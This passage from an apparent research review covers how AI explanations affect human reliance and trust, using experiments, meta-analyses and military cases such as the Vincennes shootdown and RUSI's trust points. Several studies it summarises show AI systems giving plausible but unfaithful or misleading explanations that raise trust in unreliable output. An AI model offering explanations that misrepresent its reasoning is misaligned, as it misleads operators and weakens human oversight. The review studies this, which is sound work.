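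In the same experiment, participants relied more on the AI when they were shown that its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed. Displaying the agreement raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no sign that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts disagreed, displaying them had no effect on decisions. An officer who sees that "imagery" and "signals" both support an assessment could likewise trust it too much if one model interpreted both.

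The third experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives stronger evidence that explanations help. It used questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) in which the reader evaluates a short argument. Eighty students, divided into four groups, answered ten questions with advice from an AI that was right on six.

| What students saw | Took the AI's answer when right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
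|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations used more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so they weren't accepting its advice blindly. They were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

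The result needs replication before anyone builds on it. The AI was wrong on only four questions, so the improvement in error correction depends on how students responded to four explanations, each of which may have had an unusually visible flaw. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy. One is probably a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the improvement in error correction was significant on its own. The difference in overall accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance differences between the groups.

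Written explanations helped with arguments but not with picture puzzles. One possible reason given in the paper is that readers can easily compare a written explanation with a written question, but have to translate it back into shapes to compare it with a puzzle. The models also differed. ChatGPT-5 explained the LSAT questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, explained the puzzles and miscounted shapes so often that the researchers supplied some of the counts themselves. We therefore can't tell whether the task or the quality of the explanations made the difference.

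### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. They reject the idea that people follow wrong advice because of an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it. In five studies, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, while the researchers varied the effort and benefits involved. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check.

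A calculation shows how such a choice might work. Suppose that *a* is the probability that the AI is right, *q* the share of its mistakes that a check would catch, and *L* the time lost by acting on a mistake. A check then saves, on average,

(1 − *a*) × *q* × *L*

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check catches 90% of its mistakes, and each mistake wastes five minutes, checking saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 300 = 54 seconds. Solving the maze from scratch might take 90 seconds, which is too long to be worthwhile as a check, but tracing a route that the AI has drawn might take only 10. Showing the route as an explanation therefore reduces overreliance by making the AI's answer quicker to check, even though the person learns nothing about how the AI works.

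By the same calculation, the benefit may disappear with a better AI. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the average saving from checking falls to 5.4 seconds, and even tracing the route takes more time than it saves. Skipping the check is then sensible on average, although the person will miss the AI's rare mistakes. Checking becomes worthwhile again if a mistake wastes 50 minutes instead of five, because the average saving returns to 54 seconds.

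People don't do this arithmetic in their heads, and they may misjudge every term in it, especially how often the AI is right. If they go by a general impression of the AI, as Buçinca and colleagues argue, many may never consider checking individual cases. The two accounts are compatible, since forming a general impression is one way to avoid the effort of repeated checks, but they suggest different remedies. Making checks easier should be enough if people are weighing the effort, but people who act from habit may need something that interrupts the habit.

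### The verification argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation is useful in AI-advised decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify that the AI's answer is correct. Being easy to understand or showing how the AI reasoned matters only if it helps with that verification. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation, and that better explanation methods therefore won't help much with those tasks. Their claim is about decisions made with the AI's advice, and leaves open whether explanations are useful to an engineer repairing the system or a court reviewing it.

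A maze is the best case for verification. A person who sees only "take the north exit" would have to solve the maze to check the advice. If the route is drawn in, he can trace it, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the advice is right. He doesn't need to know what algorithm found the route or trust the machine that drew it. If the route crosses a wall, the advice could still be right, because a different route may lead to the same exit, but the error is a clear warning to look again.

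A cited source is a weaker aid because the reader still has to decide whether to trust it. If an AI system concludes that a bridge can carry trucks and cites an engineer's survey, an officer can open the survey and see whether the AI read it correctly, but he can't tell from it whether the engineer was right or whether a later survey contradicts it. Checking the survey also takes minutes, compared with seconds for the maze. Still, it catches a common failure in language models, a confident statement that the source doesn't support.

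Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied people who could check sources easily. They asked 208 people recruited online to consider eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as its construction used. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict and said how certain it was, and participants could open the two documents it had based both on. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, and the third saw no reasons. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

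| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |

People in all three groups distinguished fairly well between right and wrong verdicts, and the explanations made no reliable difference. They reported using the documents in 68% of decisions, more than any other information, which suggests that they relied mainly on the documents to judge the verdicts. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues describe, no more than about 28% of people followed links to outside sources. In this study the documents opened in the same window, which fits the idea that a little extra effort discourages people from checking.

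But the experiment can't prove that the documents improved decisions, because every group had access to them. Participants who received reasons opened fewer documents. In those two groups, 55% and 57% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% in the group without reasons. Opening fewer may have been an efficient use of time, since their decisions were about as good, but it would be risky if the reasons misreported the documents. Some participants also treated a document as credible just because it contained statistics, although the researchers had removed all information about its source.

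Warren and colleagues first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false. In pilot sessions, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. When people can easily check a claim themselves, the AI's verdict can become almost redundant. The AI is then useful mainly for finding the documents, which can still save a staff officer a day's work.

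A list of feature weights is the least helpful explanation for telling good advice from bad. Suppose the transport office's model flags a truck and attributes the flag mainly to four repairs in the past year. The officer can check that the truck had four repairs, which rules out a data error, but the weight on repairs doesn't help him judge whether the truck will break down on its next trip. For that, he would have to send a mechanic to look at it, which he could have done without seeing the weights. The same problem applies to pass marks and incomes, the subjects of Marusich's experiment. An explanation might show that the model expects a student to pass, probably because of few absences, but nobody can confirm the prediction before the result is known.

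The theory accounts for most of these results, but "only" may be too strong. An explanation can give someone good reason to doubt an answer without letting him verify it. If the chart shows that the flag is based mainly on hot oil, and the officer knows that this truck's temperature sensor is faulty, he should trust the flag less, although he still doesn't know whether the truck is sound. Fok and Weld could reply that this is partial verification. That would save the theory but make it harder to test, because almost any useful hint would then count as partial verification.

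The picture puzzles are a harder case. Their rules are fixed and visible, so a student who reads that each row adds one triangle can count the triangles. Yet the written explanations didn't help. Perhaps checking took too much time or effort, or perhaps the explanations were too poor to support it. Either way, being able to verify an answer in principle isn't enough. Before assuming that an explanation will help people catch mistakes, a designer would need to time them as they use it to try to prove an answer right or wrong.

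### What the meta-analyses compare

Three comparisons are easy to confuse in summaries of this research, and the first experiment with picture puzzles contains all three. The first measures the effect of advice, and seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points. The second measures the effect of explanation, and adding one lowered accuracy by one point. The third compares the assisted students with the AI alone, and they finished 27 points below the 76% accuracy that the researchers had quoted for it. Even with an excellent explanation, people using the AI could still do worse than the AI alone.

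According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI assistance improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no further effect. Marusich and colleagues cite the meta-analysis for the same conclusion and note that results may depend on the task. They mention an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which explanations improved decisions about picking mushrooms.

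As with the pooled studies of vehicle operators, failing to find an average effect doesn't show that the effect is zero. Even Mishra's experiment, with 240 participants making 16 decisions each, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 3.7 percentage points. It found a benefit of 2.9 points, which smaller experiments would usually miss. Explanations seem to have no large, general benefit, but they may have a small one.

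Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from more than 100 experimental studies to compare people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than either alone when people working alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. One possible reason is that people who are better at the task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

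*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up, uses AI agents to find and screen studies and extract their results, so that the analysis can be updated as new experiments appear. It reports a larger deficit, *g* = −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This suggests that newer research hasn't overturned the earlier finding, but it isn't good evidence that human–AI teams have become worse, because the intervals of the two analyses overlap widely.

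Both averages compare the team with its better member, not explained advice with unexplained advice, so neither measures the effect of explanations. The results still matter to anyone who proposes explanations as the safeguard that makes human oversight work. When the AI is more accurate than the operator, the operator's corrections usually do more harm than good. In the used-car experiment, for example, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%.

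*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies that separated responses to right and wrong advice, lists explanations based on features and on similar examples, two common kinds, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. The review tallies conclusions and gives no average effect size. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so the review can't show whether people who know the task would get more from the same explanations.

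### Experts and novices

The verification argument suggests that explanations would help experts more, because experts can check more reasons and check them faster. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student who had just solved a mathematics problem and judged whether it was effective praise, which should credit the student's effort rather than ability. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases. Different displays showed GPT-4's answer, the passages it labelled as good praise, its written reasons, or some combination of these.

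Chen and colleagues report participants' error rates separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so how often participants agreed with the AI can be calculated from these rates. The top row is a baseline that shows how often participants' answers matched the AI's when they hadn't seen the AI's answers.

| Display | Tutors agreed when AI right / wrong | Gap | Novices agreed when AI right / wrong | Gap |
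|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% / 52% | 23 | 78% / 54% | 24 |
| Answer | 79% / 66% | 13 | 87% / 76% | 11 |
| Answer and highlights | 80% / 65% | 14 | 90% / 79% | 11 |
| Answer and reasons | 84% / 75% | 9 | 89% / 80% | 9 |
| All three | 84% / 72% | 12 | 92% / 84% | 8 |

(The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.)

Written reasons significantly increased agreement with the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Highlighting had no reliable effect on agreement with either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and no group reached the 80% it would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Written reasons also made each decision take about three-quarters longer, at roughly 10 seconds instead of six for tutors and 12 instead of seven for novices.

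The gap has to shrink as agreement approaches 100%, so a narrower gap doesn't by itself prove worse discernment. Psychologists correct for this with *d*′, a measure from signal detection theory that separates discernment from willingness to say yes. It converts each agreement rate into a position on the bell curve before subtracting one from the other. Calculated from the group averages, *d*′ falls from 0.41 to 0.34 for tutors and from 0.42 to 0.37 for novices when reasons are added to the AI's answer. These small declines could be chance, but neither group shows the improvement that explanations are supposed to bring.

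Tutors accepted less of the AI's advice than novices did. They avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers, and across all the displays they scored 71% to the novices' 75%. Whether their scepticism was a mistake depends on how one judges reliance. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI was right in the case at hand, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following it was the better bet beforehand. A tutor who rejected a wrong answer did well by the first standard. By the second, someone who is right 70% of the time alone should usually follow the AI, which is right 80% of the time, if they can't tell which of its answers are right.

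The comparison is limited evidence about expertise because the tutors weren't better than the novices at this task. Without AI, tutors were right 69.6% of the time and novices 71.4%. Everyone had just completed a short course on effective praise, which gave the novices much of the relevant knowledge. The tutors were also young, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the novices. The study probably shows how people behave when they consider themselves qualified, whether or not they have an advantage.

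Confidence had a similar effect on the students who solved picture puzzles. When they disagreed with the AI, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's in 82% of cases, and those most confident did so in 36%. Resisting the AI's advice in this way is useful only if more confident people are also more skilled. There is a little evidence that knowledge helps, since participants in the used-car experiment who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. An experienced officer who judges terrain much better than a novice might therefore benefit from a reason that neither group of Chen's participants could use.

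Written explanations might also make experienced staff less independent. When the tutors in Chen's study saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 66% of its mistakes, significantly fewer than the novices did. When they also saw written reasons, they accepted 75%, and the difference from the novices was no longer significant. It became significant again when the display also highlighted passages. An armed force that relies on experienced staff to resist bad advice should test whether they still resist it when it comes with a well-written argument.

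## When disclosure weakens or inflates confidence in the system

A display can change how much an operator trusts a system without helping him judge its recommendations. He may take a column of weights as a sign of careful engineering, or as a sign that nobody considered who would read it. Either reaction can affect how closely he checks the next recommendation and whether he keeps using the system.

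### Three routes to trust

In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See described three ways people come to trust automation, which the National Academies committee applies to AI explanations. Analytic trust comes from understanding the reasoning behind a conclusion. Analogic trust comes from recognising a familiar pattern, as when people trust someone as a pilot because he talks like one, regardless of what he says. Affective trust is an emotional reaction, since people tend to trust what makes them feel good, safe or rewarded.

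A single technical display, such as the truck model's weight table, can act on all three routes. On the analytic route, the transport officer may work through the table, notice that it ignores the road surface, and trust the model less for trips on gravel. This takes time and some ease with numbers. The table also looks nothing like a mechanic's report, and the committee thinks unfamiliar presentations, such as "intensely mathematical" ones, may lower analogic trust. Finally, the table may make the officer feel stupid, or pleased that the engineers have hidden nothing, and either feeling affects his trust by the affective route.

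Only the analytic route depends on the actual numbers. If a clerk had typed 0.06 instead of 0.6 as the weight for repairs, the table would look just as scientific and the officer would feel the same about it. The other routes can still be rational. Few people can talk convincingly like a pilot without being one, so a person's manner is fair evidence of competence. Manner is much weaker evidence about a language model, which can write in the vocabulary of any trade whether or not its answer is right.

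### A disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested three levels of disclosure on 103 learners in an online course. Each learner had written an essay, graded it, and submitted it for other learners to grade. An algorithm then adjusted the peer grades to allow for harsh, lenient or careless graders. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third read the explanation and saw each peer's grade before and after adjustment.

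Everyone then rated how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6 and counted a learner as disappointed if the grade was more than two points below the learner's own.

| What learners saw | Trust when disappointed | Trust when not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
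| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the process less than other learners, except in the group that saw the explanation without the peer grades. The level of disclosure made no reliable difference to average trust across all learners, so a study that ignored their expectations would have missed this effect.

The evidence for this pattern is thinner than the table suggests. Kizilcec tested the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners, and the explanation closed it partly because satisfied learners who read it trusted the process less (3.70 against 4.18). The published effect sizes imply that only 15 to 20 disappointed learners saw no explanation, and as few saw the explanation with the peer grades. If about half the learners who saw the explanation alone were also disappointed, a rough test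 gives *p* ≈ .08 for the rise in disappointed learners' trust from 3.02 to 3.72 with the explanation, and *p* ≈ .03 for the fall to 2.77 when the grades were added. The evidence that adding the grades lowered their trust is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that the explanation raised it.

Kizilcec suggests that the peer grades either confused people, who rated their own understanding lower when shown the grades, or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Confusion would have lowered the trust score directly, because understanding was one of the score's four parts.

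It is also unclear which learners had the right amount of trust. Nobody checked the grades against an instructor's, and a learner's opinion of his own essay may be too generous. The explanation that seemed to restore trust assured learners in plain language that the procedure allowed for harsh graders. It also mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which most learners could not have evaluated. The peer grades were the only evidence on the screen, and a learner who saw that his graders had disagreed widely would have had a good reason to trust the process less.

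### Errors that a simple display hides

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a program that estimates how positive or negative people feel by adding up scores for the individual words they write. Forty-one people recruited online wrote about an emotional experience using one of two versions. One version showed only a gauge with the overall result, while the other also coloured each word according to its score. Participants then rated the program's accuracy, how positive their writing was, and how positive the program had judged it to be. The difference between the last two ratings shows how far off the writer thought the program was.

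The table gives the accuracy ratings that Springer and Whittaker's regression predicts for each size of miss.

| Size of the miss | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The coloured words lowered confidence when the gauge agreed with the writer, because they exposed mistakes the writer would otherwise have missed. One participant complained that the program had scored "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". The coloured words raised confidence when the gauge was badly wrong, apparently because people could see that the program's method was at least somewhat sensible.

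Springer and Whittaker treat this reassurance as a benefit, but the people reassured had just seen the program fail. Accuracy ratings closely followed the size of the miss when people saw only the gauge (*r* = −0.90), but this relationship almost disappeared when they saw the coloured words (*r* = −0.18). The detail weakened the link between people's confidence and the result they had just seen.

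Some of the lost confidence was deserved. A program that scores words one at a time can't account for the "not" in "not thrilled", so it will misjudge other texts even if it happened to get this one right. In a test on new texts, its scores explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods. But in interviews with 12 students, several also objected that the program had marked the word "I" as slightly negative. That objection was mistaken, because people in a low mood do use "I" more often.

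Not everyone lost confidence, either. For a companion paper, *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), which appears to use the same 12 interviews, Springer and Whittaker had 74 people try both versions. Beforehand, participants expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred each version, and average trust didn't differ reliably. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge alone said it took their writing as a whole into account. Both versions scored individual words in the same way, so the simpler display had given these users too high an opinion of the program.

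One participant could not overlook that the program had marked "isolated", the most negative word in the text, as unimportant. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Alarcon and Capiola describe all-or-none thinking, the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes a mistake. This belief would produce the participant's reaction, and someone who holds it will lose too much confidence when a display reveals any error, however minor.

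### Explanations with nothing in them

People sometimes accept an uninformative reason, such as "because I have to make copies" from someone asking to go first at the photocopier. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience is small. They proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to. Kizilcec's results fit this idea, since disappointment would have been such a prompt.

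In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether people also accept empty reasons from software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real one or an empty one, such as "The system recommends soup because it calculated that soup is suitable." Trust was similar with empty and real explanations. But with about ten people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so real explanations may still have increased trust considerably more than empty ones.

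Even so, the experiment shows why a rise in trust is hard to interpret without an empty explanation for comparison. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, the Bayesian optimisation experiment described earlier, total trust scores rose from their baseline with all three formats. The explanations' content may have caused this, but so might the mere presence of an explanation, or practice with the task.

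Explanations can also raise trust in an unreliable system. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used such a system for a task where they could hardly judge whether its answers were right. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted it significantly more than those who saw only its predictions, and they moved their initial predictions towards the system's.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the opposite when people judged whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Participants tended to stick with their own intuitions, which may explain the difference. People who have no idea of the answer have little basis for rejecting a bad explanation. Many intelligence assessments are closer to that situation, because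 nobody learns the right answer until much later.

### Numbers that people couldn't interpret

Ehsan and colleagues showed people videos of three simulated robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. One robot gave reasons in everyday language, another only announced its moves ("I will stand still"), and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the algorithm's estimates of how good each possible move was. All three robots made the same moves, with the same successes and failures. The participants were 96 students taking an AI course and 53 people with no knowledge of AI or programming.

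*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which summarises the experiment, reports that both groups had "unwarranted faith in numbers". The AI students ranked the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, although they found it harder to understand. They associated mathematics with logical thinking. Some of the untrained participants reasoned that anything so hard to read must come from an intelligent machine.

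Untrained people, however, had less confidence in the robot with the numbers to do the job than in the robot that announced its moves, and as a group they showed no preference when judging which of the three robots was most intelligent. Their lower confidence fits the National Academies committee's suggestion about unfamiliar mathematics. The AI students were about equally confident in the robot with the numbers and the one that announced its moves, so for them too the numbers made the robot seem intelligent without increasing confidence in it.

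Since the robots behaved identically, their performance gave no reason to trust one more than another. The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall, but its reasons had the least to do with how it chose its moves. A separate language system had written them to sound like a person doing the task. The numbers, which almost nobody could understand, determined the moves. *Explainability Pitfalls* warns that a dishonest designer could exploit people's faith in numbers by displaying manipulated ones.

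### Separating justified from unjustified changes

A drop in trust is useful if the display revealed a real weakness in the system, but not if it merely confused people. Researchers can distinguish these cases by building a reliable and an unreliable version of the same system and showing each version to some people with the display and to others without it. The table gives invented trust ratings, from 0 to 100, for three possible displays.

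| Display | Trust in reliable version | Trust in unreliable version | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| One that reveals the weakness | 65 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| One that confuses people | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| One that reassures everybody | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The average falls by ten points with both the revealing display and the confusing one, so an experiment that reported only averages could not distinguish them. The useful measure is how much the display widens the gap. Writing *T* for average trust,

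change in gap = (*T* reliable − *T* unreliable, with display) − (*T* reliable − *T* unreliable, without display)

The figure is 30 points for the revealing display and zero for the other two. Averages may also hide an effect in the operator experiments where uncertainty displays left average trust unchanged, if people came to trust the confident outputs more and the uncertain ones less.

A wide gap between people's trust in the two versions doesn't prove that their trust is calibrated, because they may trust both too much or too little. To check, the researcher could also ask participants how many of each version's next 100 recommendations will be right. If the true figures are 90 and 60, people who answer 90 and 60 are well calibrated, while people who answer 60 and 30 see the same difference but trust both versions too little. The main drawback of this design is that detecting a change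 in the gap takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large difference between two displays on a single system.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment with classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time and gave no explanations, faithful ones or random ones. Explanations lowered people's stated trust in the best classifier, even though it deserved that trust, and made no difference to their trust in the worst, so the gap between the two narrowed. The comparison is a little unfair because the worst classifier was obviously useless, so trust in it may have had little room to fall.

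*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, even though the system was trustworthy. BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so they can give a complete account of their reasoning. Shorter, contrastive explanations, which say why the agent chose one action over a particular alternative, produced higher trust than full ones, although participants didn't consistently prefer them. The paper suggests that the length or complexity of the full explanations may have lowered trust, but this is speculation.

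A short and faithful explanation can also cause an unjustified loss of confidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, notes that explanation methods often highlight suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the outcome but improve the model's predictions. Suppose trucks break down equally often in all weathers, but their oil sensors read too high on hot days. A good model would correct the readings by subtracting part of the air temperature, which might then get a large weight. An officer who knows that the weather doesn't affect breakdowns would naturally take this weight for a mistake, and trust the model less because of a correction that makes it more accurate.

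### What trust ratings predict

There is no good general figure for how often trust ratings predict behaviour, and the answer depends on whether "behaviour" means how much advice people follow or whether they follow the right advice. Across the six groups in the two RoboLeader experiments, average trust was more closely related to the number of recommendations people accepted (*r* = 0.93) than to the number of correct decisions (*r* = 0.53). With only six averages, the weaker correlation could easily be chance, and much of the stronger one arises because trust and acceptance were both lower in the second experiment.

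Other results are mixed. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, misleading explanations raised both trust ratings and agreement with the system. Papenmeier, by contrast, reports in a thesis on accurate and truthful explanations that the trust people stated did not match the trust they showed in their behaviour. In the experiment with the three classifiers, explanations never raised stated trust. But judging by how participants changed their own answers, the 76% classifier had the highest rate of trust with faithful explanations and the highest rate of mistrust with random ones.

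Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness, alongside measures of behaviour. The review concludes that these ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. One reason is that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Alarcon and Capiola also distinguish the cues a system gives from how people interpret them, and a questionnaire records only the interpretation.

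## What commanders need to know

An operator who doubts a recommendation can look at the radar picture or camera feed. A commander usually hears the recommendation in a briefing, after several people have shortened it, and has to judge whether any of them checked it. The commander also makes decisions that no recommendation covers, such as whether units should use the system and in which mode.

### Filtered reports and late results

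A good explanation on an analyst's screen doesn't help a commander who never hears it. Suppose a planning tool recommends a route across a bridge but warns that recent rain may have weakened the banks. The advice passes through an analyst, a section head, the chief of staff and a briefer. If each of them has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of passing on the warning, the commander has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of hearing it.

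In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that the ship's Aegis air-defence system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Ding (2024), who studied accidents involving military software, writes that Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and matched its old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate figures for the wrong aircraft. Or they may have misread a falling range as a falling altitude. A description of how Aegis classifies aircraft would not have revealed either mistake to the captain, but an alert that the track number had changed might have revealed the first.

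Commanders also learn slowly from results. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) contrast armed forces with financial firms, where frequent trades keep testing the software's output. Armed forces seldom fight, and the results of a senior commander's decision take time to appear and also have many other causes. A commander may therefore use a system for years without finding out how often it is wrong.

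Few experiments have put real commanders in this position. Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly, and they called for experiments under operational conditions. Most participants in the convoy and robot experiments were students sitting at the screen themselves. Advice about what commanders need therefore rests mainly on interviews, accident inquiries and argument. An inquiry can show that someone lacked a crucial fact, but not how often supplying such facts would improve decisions.

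### RUSI's five points of trust

Balis and O'Neill identify five points at which people need an appropriate level of trust. They drew on published research and interviews with experts and users, and built on an earlier report by the defence company QinetiQ. The questions in the table are examples.

| Trust point | What it covers | What a commander might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The purpose of using AI | Should we use this system for this job? |
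| Data | The inputs | Could the enemy have planted some of this? |
| Process | How the system and the people around it handle the data | Who checks the output before I hear it? |
| Output | The results | Does this fit what else we know? |
| Organisational ecosystem | The structure of the headquarters, with its checks and balances | Who can stop the system if it fails? |

Of the five questions, only the one about process trust depends much on how the algorithm works, and it also covers how well the staff do their part. Showing a commander the algorithm therefore answers only part of that question.

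Balis and O'Neill describe the five points of trust as multiplicative, so if trust at one point is zero, overall trust is zero. This works well when trust at one point fails completely. If the enemy controls the data, for example, good staff work can't rescue the output. But the formula fits badly with their advice to rely less on process trust as AI becomes harder to understand, and to strengthen the other points instead. They give no scale, but suppose each point runs from 0 to 1. If process trust is 0.3 and the other four are 0.9, the product is 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.20. Even with the other four at 1, it can't exceed 0.3. To avoid this limit, they would have to let process trust come from testing as well as from understanding.

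They come close to saying so. In their view, demanding high levels of explainability is "not a permanent solution", because it denies armed forces the more powerful neural networks. They point out that an explanation is a story about a decision, and that a compelling one need not be true. They write that rigorous testing "may prove sufficient" for systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, but admit that there is no satisfactory way to test a system that continues to learn. An armed force could avoid this problem by freezing the software and retesting it after each update, but the software would then adapt more slowly to new enemy tactics.

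Balis and O'Neill also want commanders to judge whether an output fits their understanding of the situation. Their example of good intuition is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a warning of five American missiles and held back his report because the warning didn't feel right. The crew of the *Vincennes* also had a sense of the situation, because intelligence had led them to expect an attack that weekend, but that sense may have misled them. Petrov's case shows that intuition can correct a machine, but it isn't evidence that intuition usually does.

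### Trusting the people behind the machine

When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment. The army restored their confidence by insisting that the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. Balis and O'Neill, who heard the story from a retired French colonel, use it to illustrate transitive trust, in which people trust a machine because they trust the person responsible for it.

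The safe landing was weak evidence that the machine packed parachutes reliably. If it packed one in 1,000 badly, a single jump would still succeed 99.9% of the time. The supervisor's willingness to jump was better evidence, because he knew the machine and couldn't pick his own parachute. The rule also gave him a strong reason to fix any faults.

Neither advantage carries over easily to software for commanders. The developer of a targeting system isn't usually near the target, and someone who vouches for the software based on last month's tests can't be sure what it will do when the enemy changes tactics. The story is also evidence only about confidence, not about whether the machine packed parachutes better than people had. Balis and O'Neill expect this kind of trust to weaken as systems spread beyond the small group of users who know the designers.

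Contact with developers is probably more valuable for what the developers learn. Balis and O'Neill report that French procurement rules let certain units deal directly with AI suppliers. According to Ding, US military software projects usually fix their requirements at the start and get feedback from operators only near the end, when changes are expensive. The psychologist John Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on an early interface for the Patriot air-defence system could have changed its settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

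### How much detail suits each level

Balis and O'Neill argue that people should work at a level of abstraction suited to their task. A brigade headquarters needs a general picture of the state of its units, while a sergeant needs to know how each soldier is doing. They base this on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s.

In its simplest form, the law applies to someone who faces *D* kinds of disturbance and has *R* possible responses. If each response gives a different result for every disturbance, that person can't reduce the number of different results below *D*/*R*. For example, someone who has three responses to twelve kinds of disturbance will be left with at least four different results, however well they choose.

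This sets a minimum number of responses, not a maximum amount of information, so it doesn't by itself imply that a commander should see less. But a brigade commander who can only approve, restrict or withdraw a targeting tool has three responses, and he can use only information that would change which one he picks. Feature weights would rarely change his choice, but news that the tool has started to confuse ambulances with troop carriers certainly would. Subordinates should handle the rest of the variety because they have more responses available.

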